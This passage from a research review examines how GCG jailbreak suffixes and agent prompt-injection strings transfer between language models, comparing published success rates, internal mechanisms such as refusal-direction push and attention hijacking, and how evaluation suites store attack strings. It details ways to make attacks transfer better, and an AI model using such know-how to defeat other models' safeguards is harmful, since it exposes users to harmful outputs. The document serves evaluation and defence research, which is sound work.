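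Huang and colleagues also compared trying one suffix with trying 50, counting an attack as successful if any of the 50 worked. On HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, the extra tries helped most on the models where a single suffix worked least often. The success rate rose from 73 to 85 per cent on GPT-4o-mini and from 43 to 71 per cent on o1-mini, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. On a Llama 3 model with a defence called circuit breakers, it rose from 25 to 65 per cent.

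### Defended copies and newer models in early 2026

A suffix can fail on a copy of its source model that has a small set of added weights. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Vicuna in *TrapSuffix*. They trained the added weights as a defence, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged. The training draws suffix searches toward certain rare "trap" tokens, which are meant either to make the attack fail or to mark the suffix so that the defender can recognise it.

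Du and colleagues tested a suffix attack designed for transfer on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. On the undefended models, the attack succeeded on 89 per cent of requests to Qwen, 38 per cent to Llama 3 and 81 per cent to Vicuna. When suffixes from these models were used on the defended copies, the success rate fell to zero for all three. Suffixes from the defended copies still had a limited effect on some of the undefended models, so the paper's summary of "near-zero bidirectional transferability" is a little too strong.

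The paper also departs from the usual definition of success by counting a harmful reply as a failed attack if the suffix contains trap tokens, since the defender could trace it. When Du and colleagues ran the transfer attack directly against the defended models, 91 attempts produced harmful replies, all with traceable suffixes. By the usual definition, that would be a success rate of about 30 per cent, assuming 100 requests for each of the three models. The zero success rate for suffixes from undefended models is more believable. Nothing steered searches on those models towards trap tokens, so few of their suffixes would have been traceable.

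The study also tested suffixes from the undefended models on seven other models, which provides more recent data on ordinary transfer. The figures are percentages.

| Target model | Suffixes from Qwen 2.5 7B | Suffixes from Llama 3 8B | Suffixes from Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen 2 14B | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 25 | 47 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 14 | 2 |
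| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 1 |

Most of the transfer success rates are 16 per cent or lower, even though the attack was built for transfer. Yi 1.5 was much easier to attack than the other models, but the comparison does not include results for requests without a suffix, so Yi 1.5 might have given some of its harmful replies anyway. High success on the source model did not mean that suffixes would transfer well. Suffixes from Llama 3, the model on which the attack had been least successful, had the highest or joint highest rate on five of the seven targets.

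### Agents in June 2026

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested newer commercial models on a different task, indirect prompt injection against agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email or move money. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a message or a calendar entry, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries it out. The attacker has to get the model to obey the wrong person, rather than to answer a forbidden request.

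Hofer and colleagues used GCG to optimise strings on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each string has 15 tokens before the planted instruction and 15 after it, so it is not a pure suffix. Some strings were optimised for one combination of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and others for 18 combinations at once. The researchers then sent the strings unchanged to seven other models. They tested 20 combinations, with four searches for each combination and six runs of each string. A program checked whether the agent had performed the attacker's action, so the results do not depend on a judge's reading of the reply.

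| Model | Strings for one combination | Strings for many combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Within the Qwen3 family, the strings were between a third and three quarters as successful on other models as on the source model. The paper summarises the success rates on those other models as 25 to 36 per cent, but its detailed results go as low as 21.7 per cent. Strings optimised for many combinations were less successful on the source model but more successful on all three larger Qwen models. This fits the earlier finding that a search over many requests is less likely to exploit the details of a single request.

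The optimised tokens may not account for all of the success within the family. On Qwen3-4B, the planted instruction alone worked in about a quarter of the tests set in a workplace chat system and a fifth of those set in a bank, though almost never in the other two settings. The transfer comparison has no instruction-only baseline for the larger models.

Outside the family, transfer almost disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, but only for the strings optimised on many combinations. The researchers ran only four such searches, so one unusually good string could account for much of the 7.7 per cent.

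Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write general-purpose injections and refine them using replies from the GPT-5 agent under attack. Of these attempts, 4.7 per cent succeeded, and at least one of four independent searches succeeded on 30 per cent of combinations. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the injections, only 0.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. Strings transferred from the small open models had a success rate below 1 per cent in the same tests. The commercial models in the study date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

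### Why the figures differ

GPT-3.5 appears in most of these studies, so it shows how far apart the results can be for one target.

| Study | Source | How the study counted | Success on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four strings | 86.6% |
| Zou and colleagues | Vicuna | Better of two suffixes | 34.3% |
| *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* | Llama 2 | Best of 50 suffixes | 50% |
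| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 | Plain GCG on held-out requests | 20% |
| Du and colleagues | Llama 3 | Attack designed for transfer | 14% |
| Du and colleagues | Vicuna | Attack designed for transfer | 2% |

The versions of GPT-3.5 may differ, since OpenAI updated the model and may have trained later versions to resist published attacks. But the first two rows differ by 52 points even though they come from the same study and the same version. Some of that gap comes from the Guanaco models, and the rest comes from allowing more strings per request.

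Whether a study reports the average or the best case also explains much of the apparent conflict between Meade and colleagues and Huang and colleagues. Two researchers can accurately report different results for the same method. Suppose one suffix in ten transfers well. A researcher who makes three suffixes will get no good ones 73 per cent of the time and report poor transfer, while one who makes 50 and picks the best will almost certainly report strong transfer.

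Bad luck does not explain the failures on Llama 2, however. Meade and colleagues tried 57 suffixes on Llama-2-7B, all optimised on sets of models that did not include it. If one in ten such suffixes were good, the chance of finding none among 57 would be well under 1 per cent. Huang and colleagues gave their paper the opposite title, but they also found that transfer to Llama 2 stayed fairly low, even with the best of 50 suffixes.

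Studies also differ in whether they leave out strings that failed on the source model. Meade and colleagues kept them in. Hofer and colleagues chose combinations where the search had worked at least some of the time, which is one reason that success on Qwen3-4B was 61.3 per cent in the transfer test but 23.0 per cent across all 80 combinations. If two of three suffixes fail on both the source and a new model, and the third works on 30 per cent of requests to the new model, the average success rate there is 10 per cent with the failures included and 30 per cent without them. Dropping the failures is closer to what an attacker would do, since anyone with the source model can test a string on it before sending it elsewhere. Keeping them gives a better estimate of how often a suffix from a single GCG run will work on a new model.

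This makes the low rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more striking, because the strings had already passed a test on the source model. It also means the Qwen3 and Llama 2 results are not direct opposites, although one shows transfer between sizes of a model and the other does not. Transfer is still not guaranteed within a model family. In tests by Du and colleagues, suffixes from Qwen 2.5 did worse on Qwen 2 than on any other target.

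The choice of judge can raise or lower the measured success rate. One reply printed by Meade and colleagues opens by agreeing to a request about stealing from a shop, then gives advice on how to avoid theft. A search for refusal phrases would count it as a success. Language models used as judges can also overcount successes. Hofer and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-5-mini, which guided one of their other attacks, with what the agents had done. GPT-5-mini identified every real success, but only 52.3 per cent of the successes it reported on Qwen3-4B were real, so its verdicts would have nearly doubled the measured rate. On GPT-5, where real successes were rare, they would have more than tripled it.

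The choice of requests also affects the results. Most of these studies used requests from AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection, which originally included 25 that mention bombs. A suffix that works on one of these will probably work on several others, so 388 requests provide less evidence than 388 unrelated ones would. Meade and colleagues used a more varied subset for this reason. Collections also differ in how often models comply without a suffix. Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of their bare AdvBench requests and 35 per cent of those in another collection, so a raw success rate on the second would start 27 points higher.

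After allowing for all of this, success still depends heavily on which model is attacked. Vicuna and the early Mistral models were easy to attack in most of the tests that included them, while Llama 2 and Gemma were hard to attack in almost all of them. The hard models had preference training, and many of the easy ones did not. But OpenAI also used preference training on GPT-3.5, which was among the easiest targets in 2023, so preference training cannot fully explain the difference.

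## Why do some suffixes transfer and others fail?

Researchers have tried to explain why transfer varies so much by measuring what a suffix does inside a model and what different models have in common.

Ball and colleagues studied four open models: Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (3 billion), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Vicuna (13 billion). For each model, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. They then analysed how each of the resulting 10,000 suffixes did on the other 99 requests, which gives 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

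### Moving a model away from refusal

At each layer of processing, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the refusal direction, v:

v = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

Adding v to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing v makes it refuse fewer harmful ones. The 2024 paper examined only one suffix on one small Qwen model, because its researchers struggled to find suffixes that worked widely. Ball and colleagues applied the idea to thousands of suffixes. They used activations from the end of the user's message, in the layer where changing v affects the model's behaviour most.

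Let a be the activation for a bare request and b the activation for the same request with a suffix. The study uses three quantities:

Refusal connectivity = a · v

Push = a · v − b · v

Orthogonal shift = ‖(b − a) − [((b − a) · v) / (v · v)] v‖

The dot product a · v multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Refusal connectivity is high if the request alone strongly activates the refusal direction. Push is how much the suffix reduces that activation, and the orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves a at right angles to v.

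Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 3) on harmful requests and (1, 3) on harmless ones. Then v is (4, 0), and two suffixes might have these effects on one request:

| | Activation | Dot product with v | Push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | (6, 2) | 24 | | |
| With suffix A | (2, 5) | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| With suffix B | (5, 9) | 20 | 4 | 7 |

Suffix B moves the activation further than suffix A does, by about 7.1 units compared with 5, but mostly perpendicular to v. If refusal depends on v, suffix A should be the better jailbreak.

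Ball and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, which estimates how each quantity changes the odds of success while holding the others fixed. They also accounted for some requests being easier than others and some suffixes being generally stronger. The table gives the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation.

| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
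|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by these quantities | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

Push has the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity has a larger one. For an average suffix and request on Qwen, the regression predicts about a 3 per cent chance of success. Increasing the push by one standard deviation raises that to about 39 per cent. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises the chance only from 0.14 to 0.41 per cent, so even a suffix with a strong push will usually fail.

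The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. On its own, it predicted success on all four models, but once the regression included push, its effect became negative on Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that push strongly probably tend to cause a large orthogonal shift too, and push may account for most of their success.

Refusal connectivity changed in the opposite way. On Qwen and Llama 2, it had no significant effect when tested alone, but a clear negative effect when tested together with push. This is plausible because push measures a change, so a request that starts far along the refusal direction can be pushed far and still end up where the model refuses.

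Ball and colleagues found that a suffix made for one request works only slightly better on requests with a similar meaning than on others. Similarity between requests explained at most 4.8 per cent of the variation in success, and almost none on Vicuna. It predicted success slightly better when they measured it with the target model's own activations than with a separate model built to compare sentences. The particular request and suffix mattered far more than the similarity between requests.

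The result on push is somewhat circular. The researchers measured push just before the reply, inside the same model that then answered or refused. A suffix that gets an answer presumably weakens the signal for refusal, so push may partly describe what a successful jailbreak looks like inside the model. The result doesn't explain why a given string has this effect on one model and not on another.

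### From one small model to another

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, all three quantities had significant effects, similar to those found within Qwen. None had a significant effect for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, but so few suffixes succeeded that the regression had almost no variation to explain, so this result is not evidence that push is irrelevant.

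The asymmetry may arise because a search on a resistant source model has to find a stronger string, while a search on an easy one can succeed with a weak string. This fits the tests by Du and colleagues, in which suffixes from Llama 3 transferred to most targets better than those from easier source models. But Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes on six resistant models and found no consistent transfer. The asymmetry may simply be due to Qwen being an easier target. Suffixes from Qwen also worked widely within Qwen, while those from Llama 3.2 rarely worked on new requests even within Llama 3.2.

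Ball and colleagues also tried two interventions, because a correlation does not show that changing the push would change the outcome. In one, they had Vicuna reword each request ten times. Wordings with lower refusal connectivity were only slightly easier to jailbreak, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, or less than 1 per cent and about 3 per cent of the variation. Some of the new wordings also presented the request as hypothetical, which could make a model more willing to answer for other reasons.

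In the other intervention, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded either push or orthogonal shift, and tested the new suffixes on Llama 3.2 with 20 requests. The best of six settings for push raised the success rate from 1.38 to 2.14 per cent across 40,000 suffix-request pairs. The best setting for orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45 to 2.65 per cent, but this was across only 2,000 pairs, where successes rose from 29 to 53. Because the test used only 100 suffixes, each with 20 requests, two unusually good suffixes could account for the whole gain. Weighting either term too heavily made the attack worse.

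Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that the refusal direction matters beyond the source model. When they penalized activity along this direction in Llama 3 during the GCG search, the resulting suffixes were much more successful on GPT-4o. This suggests that what suppresses refusal in an open model often does so in a closed one too. However, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the suffixes changed GPT-4o's activations in the same way, and the penalty might have improved the search for other reasons.

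The regressions by Ball and colleagues show only which suffixes tend to work on four models with at most 13 billion parameters. They do not test whether a suffix's push on an open model predicts its push on a closed one. A measurement inside a small open model also cannot predict what a commercial system's filters will block.

### Taking attention away from the request

Push describes where a suffix moves an activation, but not how it does so. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) looked for an explanation in attention, the step in which each token takes in information from earlier ones. They made 1,200 suffixes, each for a single request, on Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, then tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 per cent of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20 and 60 per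 cent.

Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens, part of the chat template, between the user's text and the model's reply to mark where one turn ends and the next begins. When Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped these tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly all of 1,000 previously successful attacks failed. Stopping other parts of the text from attending to it had much less effect.

They also ran the test in reverse, using 300 pairs of attacks in which one attack succeeded and the other failed on the same request. They copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then worked. The suffix therefore has most of its effect just before the reply starts, which is also where Ball and colleagues found the change in refusal.

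Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of the attention output at the last template token came from the suffix and how much from the request. GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's contribution shrank. They call this hijacking. Suffixes that hijacked more strongly tended to jailbreak a larger share of requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The pattern held in refused attempts alone, so it was not just a by-product of success.

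The correlation of 0.55 between a suffix's hijacking strength and how widely it works is moderate, and many suffixes with similar hijacking strength differ in how widely they work. The intervention tests on hijacking are more convincing than those on push. Adding a reward for hijacking to GCG's loss raised the average share of requests jailbroken from 11.2 to 20.9 per cent on Gemma 2 and from 2.1 to 9.5 per cent on Llama 3.1. On Qwen 2.5 the share rose only from 35.1 to 38.6 per cent, which is within the margins of error.

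Weakening the strongest 1 per cent of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens had the opposite effect. For attacks chosen to succeed 60 per cent of the time, it cut the success rate to between 9 and 24 per cent, depending on the model. Scores on two general tests fell by at most about 2 points.

All these results concern new requests on the same model. If the suffix drowns out the request, the details of the request matter less. This helps explain why one suffix can work on many requests, and would also fit the weak effect of similar meaning. The study did not set out to answer whether a suffix that hijacks attention in one model does so in another.

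### Do similar models share weaknesses?

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) directly compares 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. It applies a fixed set of 33 jailbreak strategies, such as role play and encoding the request, to each of 313 harmful requests. Most of the evidence is therefore about jailbreaks in general, and GCG suffixes appear only in the last experiment.

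To measure how alike two models are, Angell and colleagues gave both 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then compared the lists:

Similarity = (neighbours on both lists) / (neighbours on either list)

For example, if the two lists share 50 prompts, they contain 150 different prompts in total, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Using harmless prompts keeps the models' refusal training from affecting the measure.

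The researchers also found that a jailbreak's strength on one model was never a poor predictor of its success on another when the two models were highly similar. For dissimilar models, the prediction was sometimes poor and sometimes good, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for it to work. The relationship was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The study plots 380 pairs of models, but both measures on the plot ignore direction, so its 20 models form only 190 distinct pairs. Angell and colleagues also chose the layer for comparing activations because it predicted transfer best. Their score measures whether the strongest jailbreaks on one model are the most likely to work on the other, not how many work, so a resistant model could get a high score even if very few attacks succeeded.

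Similarity also cannot explain why suffixes transfer better in one direction between Llama 3.2 and Qwen than in the other, because the two models are equally similar whichever one supplies the suffixes. Any account of transfer has to include how resistant the target model is.

Similar models often belong to the same family and share training data, so similarity might only reflect a common origin. Angell and colleagues addressed this by making models from different families more alike. They used distillation, training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included the student's own refusals in the training data to preserve its safety training. With Gemma 2 as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

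In all three teacher-student pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student transferred better to the teacher after the student was trained on the teacher's replies. GCG suffixes optimised on the trained student also transferred better than those optimised on the original student. This is the best evidence that similarity between models causes transfer, because the researchers changed the similarity directly. A comparison with students trained on an unrelated model's replies would strengthen it, since any extra training might change which jailbreaks a student is vulnerable to.

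Zou and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for their results in 2023. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, so it is in a sense a distilled GPT-3.5, and earlier work on images had found that attacks transfer especially well between distilled models. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this by similarly distilling Claude and GPT-4. They also reported that suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's replies had a higher average success rate on commercial models than suffixes from their other source models. Because that rate is an average over several targets, it does not show whether the suffixes worked better on Claude itself.

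One explanation is that Vicuna suffixes transfer well to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5's replies, but the 2023 figures from the paper that proposed it only partly fit. After subtracting the requests that each model answered without a suffix, the better Vicuna suffix had a success rate only about 6 percentage points higher on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, which is a small advantage if this training was the main cause. In the 2026 tests by Du and colleagues, Vicuna suffixes did worse on GPT-3.5 Turbo than Llama 3 suffixes did, the opposite of what the explanation predicts, although OpenAI may have changed the model since 2023.

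Suffixes can also fail to transfer between models with a common origin, as happened between the two sizes of Llama 2. By contrast, Zou and colleagues report that suffixes made for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models. A common origin seems to help most when the target is already easy to attack.

### An older dispute about images

Researchers had already argued over why altered images fool several classifiers at once. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that classifiers learn "non-robust features", which are real patterns that people cannot see and that small changes can reverse. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the images x is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst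 allowed small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a classifier mistook them for another class, then labelled them with that class. The whole dataset looked mislabelled to a person, but a new classifier trained on it still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify the classes. Two classifiers trained on similar images will probably learn many of the same patterns, so an alteration that exploits them will fool both.

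Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust features cannot be the only cause of adversarial images, because other researchers have constructed some that do not use them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes how sharply robust and non-robust features differ, arguing that both rely on the same underlying patterns and that non-robust features may be easier for people to interpret than they appear.

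The idea that similar models share weaknesses is close to the one behind Angell and colleagues' work, and Zou and colleagues mention non-robust features as a possible reason for transfer. But the evidence from images does not directly apply to suffixes. The 2019 experiment showed that the alterations to the images could by themselves teach a new classifier about the classes, and none of the suffix studies above shows that suffixes could teach a new model anything comparable.

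Zou and colleagues also found that some apparently meaningless suffixes contained fragments that were roughly instructions to begin with agreement. They had the impression that searches over more requests and models produced more of these fragments. A readable instruction could transfer because other models can follow it too. But this cannot fully explain transfer, since a plain instruction to begin with agreement worked on only 5.7 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 34.3 per cent for the better Vicuna suffix.

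### Tokenizers and preference training

A target model with a different tokenizer will split a suffix into different tokens from those the search chose. This could weaken the suffix, but a shared tokenizer is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on several models that represent the same text with different tokens, while suffixes failed to transfer between the two Llama 2 models, which share a tokenizer. The tokenizer may still have a smaller effect, but measuring it would require models that differ in little else.

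Preference training has clearer support as an explanation. Meade and colleagues found that suffixes were hard to find on their preference-trained models even with full access to the weights. Of the three suffixes they optimised on both Llama 2 models together, two failed on both. GCG also needed fewer steps on models that had learned to refuse through fine-tuning alone. If few strings work on a model at all, a string made for another model is unlikely to be one of them. Some suffixes therefore fail to transfer because the target model is resistant, whatever its relation to the source model.

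A model's training method does not reliably predict how well it resists transferred suffixes. Among the four models that Ball and colleagues studied, Qwen 2.5 was the easiest to jailbreak with suffixes made for other requests, even though it had preference training and Vicuna had only fine-tuning. The content and amount of safety training probably matter as much as the method, but developers rarely publish enough detail to compare them.

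### Suffixes that identify a model

*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) makes use of suffixes that fail on other models, which most researchers treat as a disappointment. With its method, a developer can check whether someone else's application is running the developer's model. The developer asks the application for a random number and adds a suffix that GCG has optimised to make that one model give a particular answer. Other models should answer at random, so they would give a particular four-digit number by chance about once in 10,000 tries.

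Gubri and colleagues made 100 suffixes for each of three source models and tested them on ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The table gives the results for four-digit numbers.

| Source model | Gave the chosen number | Highest estimated rate for other models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.2% | 0.20% |
| Guanaco-7B | 100% | 0.01% |
| Vicuna-7B | 97.0% | 0.01% |

Suffixes that made a 7-billion-parameter model output a chosen random number never did so on the 13-billion-parameter version, even for Vicuna, where jailbreak suffixes had transferred between sizes almost every time. The same search method can therefore produce suffixes that transfer and suffixes that don't, even within one model family, depending on the target output. Many different replies count as a successful jailbreak, and other chat models have already learned to give them. A particular random number has no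 such advantage on a model that the search did not use.

Transfer also depended on the suffix's content. Without restrictions, the search tended to put the chosen number into the suffix as digits, words, Roman numerals or a translation into another language, where other models could read it. Gubri and colleagues blocked digits and 445 words that might hint at a number. In a separate comparison on Llama 2 suffixes, other models gave the chosen number 3.82 per cent of the time without any blocking, 1.35 per cent with only digits blocked and 0.13 per cent with the full list blocked. Removing the readable hints left mostly patterns that only the source model responded to.

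Gubri and colleagues also ran the search for 1,500 steps, three times as many as Zou and colleagues, who had seen transfer decline late in their own search. Gubri and colleagues attribute their suffixes' failure to transfer partly to overfitting from the longer search, and also to the harder goal, the blocked words and the use of a single source model. They tested the blocked words separately, but their results do not show how much the longer search or the harder goal contributed. Adding a second source model did widen the effect, as suffixes optimised on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B together worked on those models 84.8 and 81.8 per cent of the time, respectively.

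Differences in chat format may also cause transfer to fail. If a suffix works mainly through the template tokens before the reply, as Ben-Tov and colleagues found, a target with different template tokens might respond differently. Transfer from Vicuna to commercial models in 2023 shows that a suffix can still work when the template changes, but some suffixes may stop working.

Gubri and colleagues replaced Llama-2-7B-Chat's default system prompt (the instructions a developer places before the conversation) with each of eight alternatives. The suffixes still identified the model fairly well under some of these prompts, but not under others. Editing the system prompt can therefore stop a saved suffix from working on the model it was made for, even if the weights stay the same.

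## How do evaluation suites store and reuse attack strings?

An evaluation suite is a software package that combines a set of test requests, one or more ways of attacking a model, and a judge for the replies. Some suites include previously optimised attack strings and send them unchanged to whatever model the tester picks. Gubri and colleagues found that a new system prompt can be enough to stop a saved suffix from working, so a stored string is hard to interpret without a record of how it was made and tested.

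Testers of image classifiers reused attacks in this way years before anyone optimised suffixes against chatbots. *Foolbox v0.8.0* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) described a Python toolbox with a "precomputed images attack". The user loads a set of ordinary images, each paired with an altered version made by another program. For each image, the toolbox looks up the altered version and checks whether the model misclassifies it. The toolbox does not search for new alterations, so the attack works only for images in the set.

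Rauber and colleagues also listed what testers should report: the toolbox version, the images, the attacks, any changed settings, the criterion for success and the measure of alteration size. They considered results comparable between models only if all of these were the same. Suites for language models need a similar list, with a few additions.

### What the record should contain

Someone optimises an attack string on a source model and saves it. Later, a tester adds the string to a request, sends the result to a new target model and has a judge label the reply. The tester then reports the share of attempts that succeeded.

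Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the success rate for one harmful task, y, as:

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σᵢ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

Here g is the attack method, which produced the N strings x₁ to x_N, and f is the target model. The term f_T(xᵢ) is the target's reply to one string, cut off after T tokens, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A file of saved strings supplies only the x's. Repeating the measurement also requires the same target, reply length and judge, and interpreting it requires knowing how the strings were made.

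| Item in the record | Why a later tester needs it |
|---|---|
| Source model and version | To tell a direct attack from transfer to a new model |
| Original request | To tell whether the suffix is now facing a new request |
| Chat format and system prompt | A suffix may stop working if either changes |
| Search settings, and how many strings the search discarded | The best of 50 suffixes and a typical one can have very different success rates |
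| Reply length and sampling settings | Longer replies or more tries can change the success rate |
| Judge, with its version and instructions | Judges disagree about the same reply |
| Dates of the search and of each test | Providers change their products, and may train later models on published strings |

Saving an attack string can change its tokens. The search chooses tokens, but the file usually holds text, and a tokenizer may split that text differently. A lost space can have the same effect. Retesting the saved string on its source model would catch this.

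Two suites ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a separate search for each request, and got very different success rates. Mazeika and colleagues report success on 34.5 per cent of 200 requests, while *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reports 3 per cent of 100. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower GCG figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Harder requests are unlikely to be the whole reason, because 27 of their 100 came from HarmBench or the competition it grew out of, and GCG succeeded on only one of those.

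The suites also generated replies of different lengths, 512 tokens for HarmBench and 150 for JailbreakBench. Mazeika and colleagues found that reply length alone could change the success rate by up to 30 per cent when the judge searched for fixed phrases. The HarmBench judge counts a clear attempt at the harmful task even if the answer contains mistakes, while the JailbreakBench judge requires specific details. The published figures do not show how much each difference contributed, and a reader could not identify the differences from the saved strings alone.

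### Twenty-six saved prompts in garak

The free scanner garak checks language models for many kinds of failure, including data leaks and jailbreaks. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes the scanner's tests, called probes, as a mix of static, dynamic and adaptive ones.

A probe called GCGCached holds 13 saved suffixes and two requests, one about making a bomb and one about stealing from a charity. It adds each suffix to both requests and sends the resulting 26 prompts to the target. A detector called MitigationBypass then labels the replies.

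GCGCached is active by default in garak, while the probe that runs a live GCG search is not. The live probe defaults to 500 steps and 50 requests sampled from AdvBench, and it needs the target's gradients. The cached probe works on any model that accepts text and needs only 26 replies. A scan with default settings therefore tests a model against old GCG strings without running a new search.

The documentation for GCGCached links to the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, which explains the method, but does not give the source model, search settings or date for the 13 suffixes. A tester whose model resists all 26 prompts therefore cannot tell whether the suffixes came from a closely related model or a very different one, or how well they worked on that model. The documentation also lists the probe's goal as making the model disregard its system prompt, although GCG suffixes are designed to overcome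 refusal.

The latest garak documentation lists another probe with saved suffixes, AdaptiveAttacks, which is also active by default. It is named after a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who combined a handwritten prompt template with a short suffix found by random search and reused suffixes from one target as starting points on another. The probe combines a paraphrase of their template with a few precomputed suffixes and does no search, so it is a static attack despite its name. Because both the wording and the procedure differ from the original, the probe's success rate is weak evidence of how well the published attack would do on the same model.

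### Cases that any model can be tested on

HarmBench lets testers run attacks developed on one model against another. Its pipeline has three stages: an attack method turns a list of harmful tasks into test cases, which are finished prompts; the target model replies to them; and a classifier judges the replies. Because the second stage needs only the finished prompts, they can come from a search on a different model.

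Mazeika and colleagues used this to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models, some of them with defenses. For one method, they ran GCG on two Llama 2 and two Vicuna models together and used the resulting cases on every target. The table gives success rates against some of the other models on 200 of HarmBench's requests.

| Target model | Request alone | Cases from Llama 2 and Vicuna | New GCG search on the target |
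|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 15.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 46.0% | 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) | 16.5% | 45.6% | Not possible |

The reused cases did almost as well as a new search on Mistral, but only about half as well on Llama 2 and Qwen. Zephyr had no training to avoid harmful answers and complied with most requests even without a suffix (first column). Adding the suffixes slightly lowered its rate, to 78.6 per cent, so that figure is not a sign of strong transfer.

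The researchers released their test cases and results in February 2024 as a 10.4-gigabyte download, *HarmBench Results (1.0)* (2024). The download page lists a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, that users can check to confirm they have the same version. A small fraction of the cases were unfinished at release because of problems with certain models.

The release leaves out the logs of the text attacks to save space, but the researchers offered to supply them. These logs hold the intermediate strings and their losses. Zou and colleagues saw that the last string a search produces does not always transfer best, so the intermediate strings could be useful.

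### An archive open to submissions

HarmBench released its cases as a finished dataset, but JailbreakBench accepts new attacks from other researchers. Its archive began with four kinds of attack, including GCG suffixes and a well-known handwritten jailbreak. Each record holds the request, its category, the full attack prompt, the model's reply, the judge's verdict, and the number of queries and tokens used. The archive also stores each attack's settings and overall success rate.

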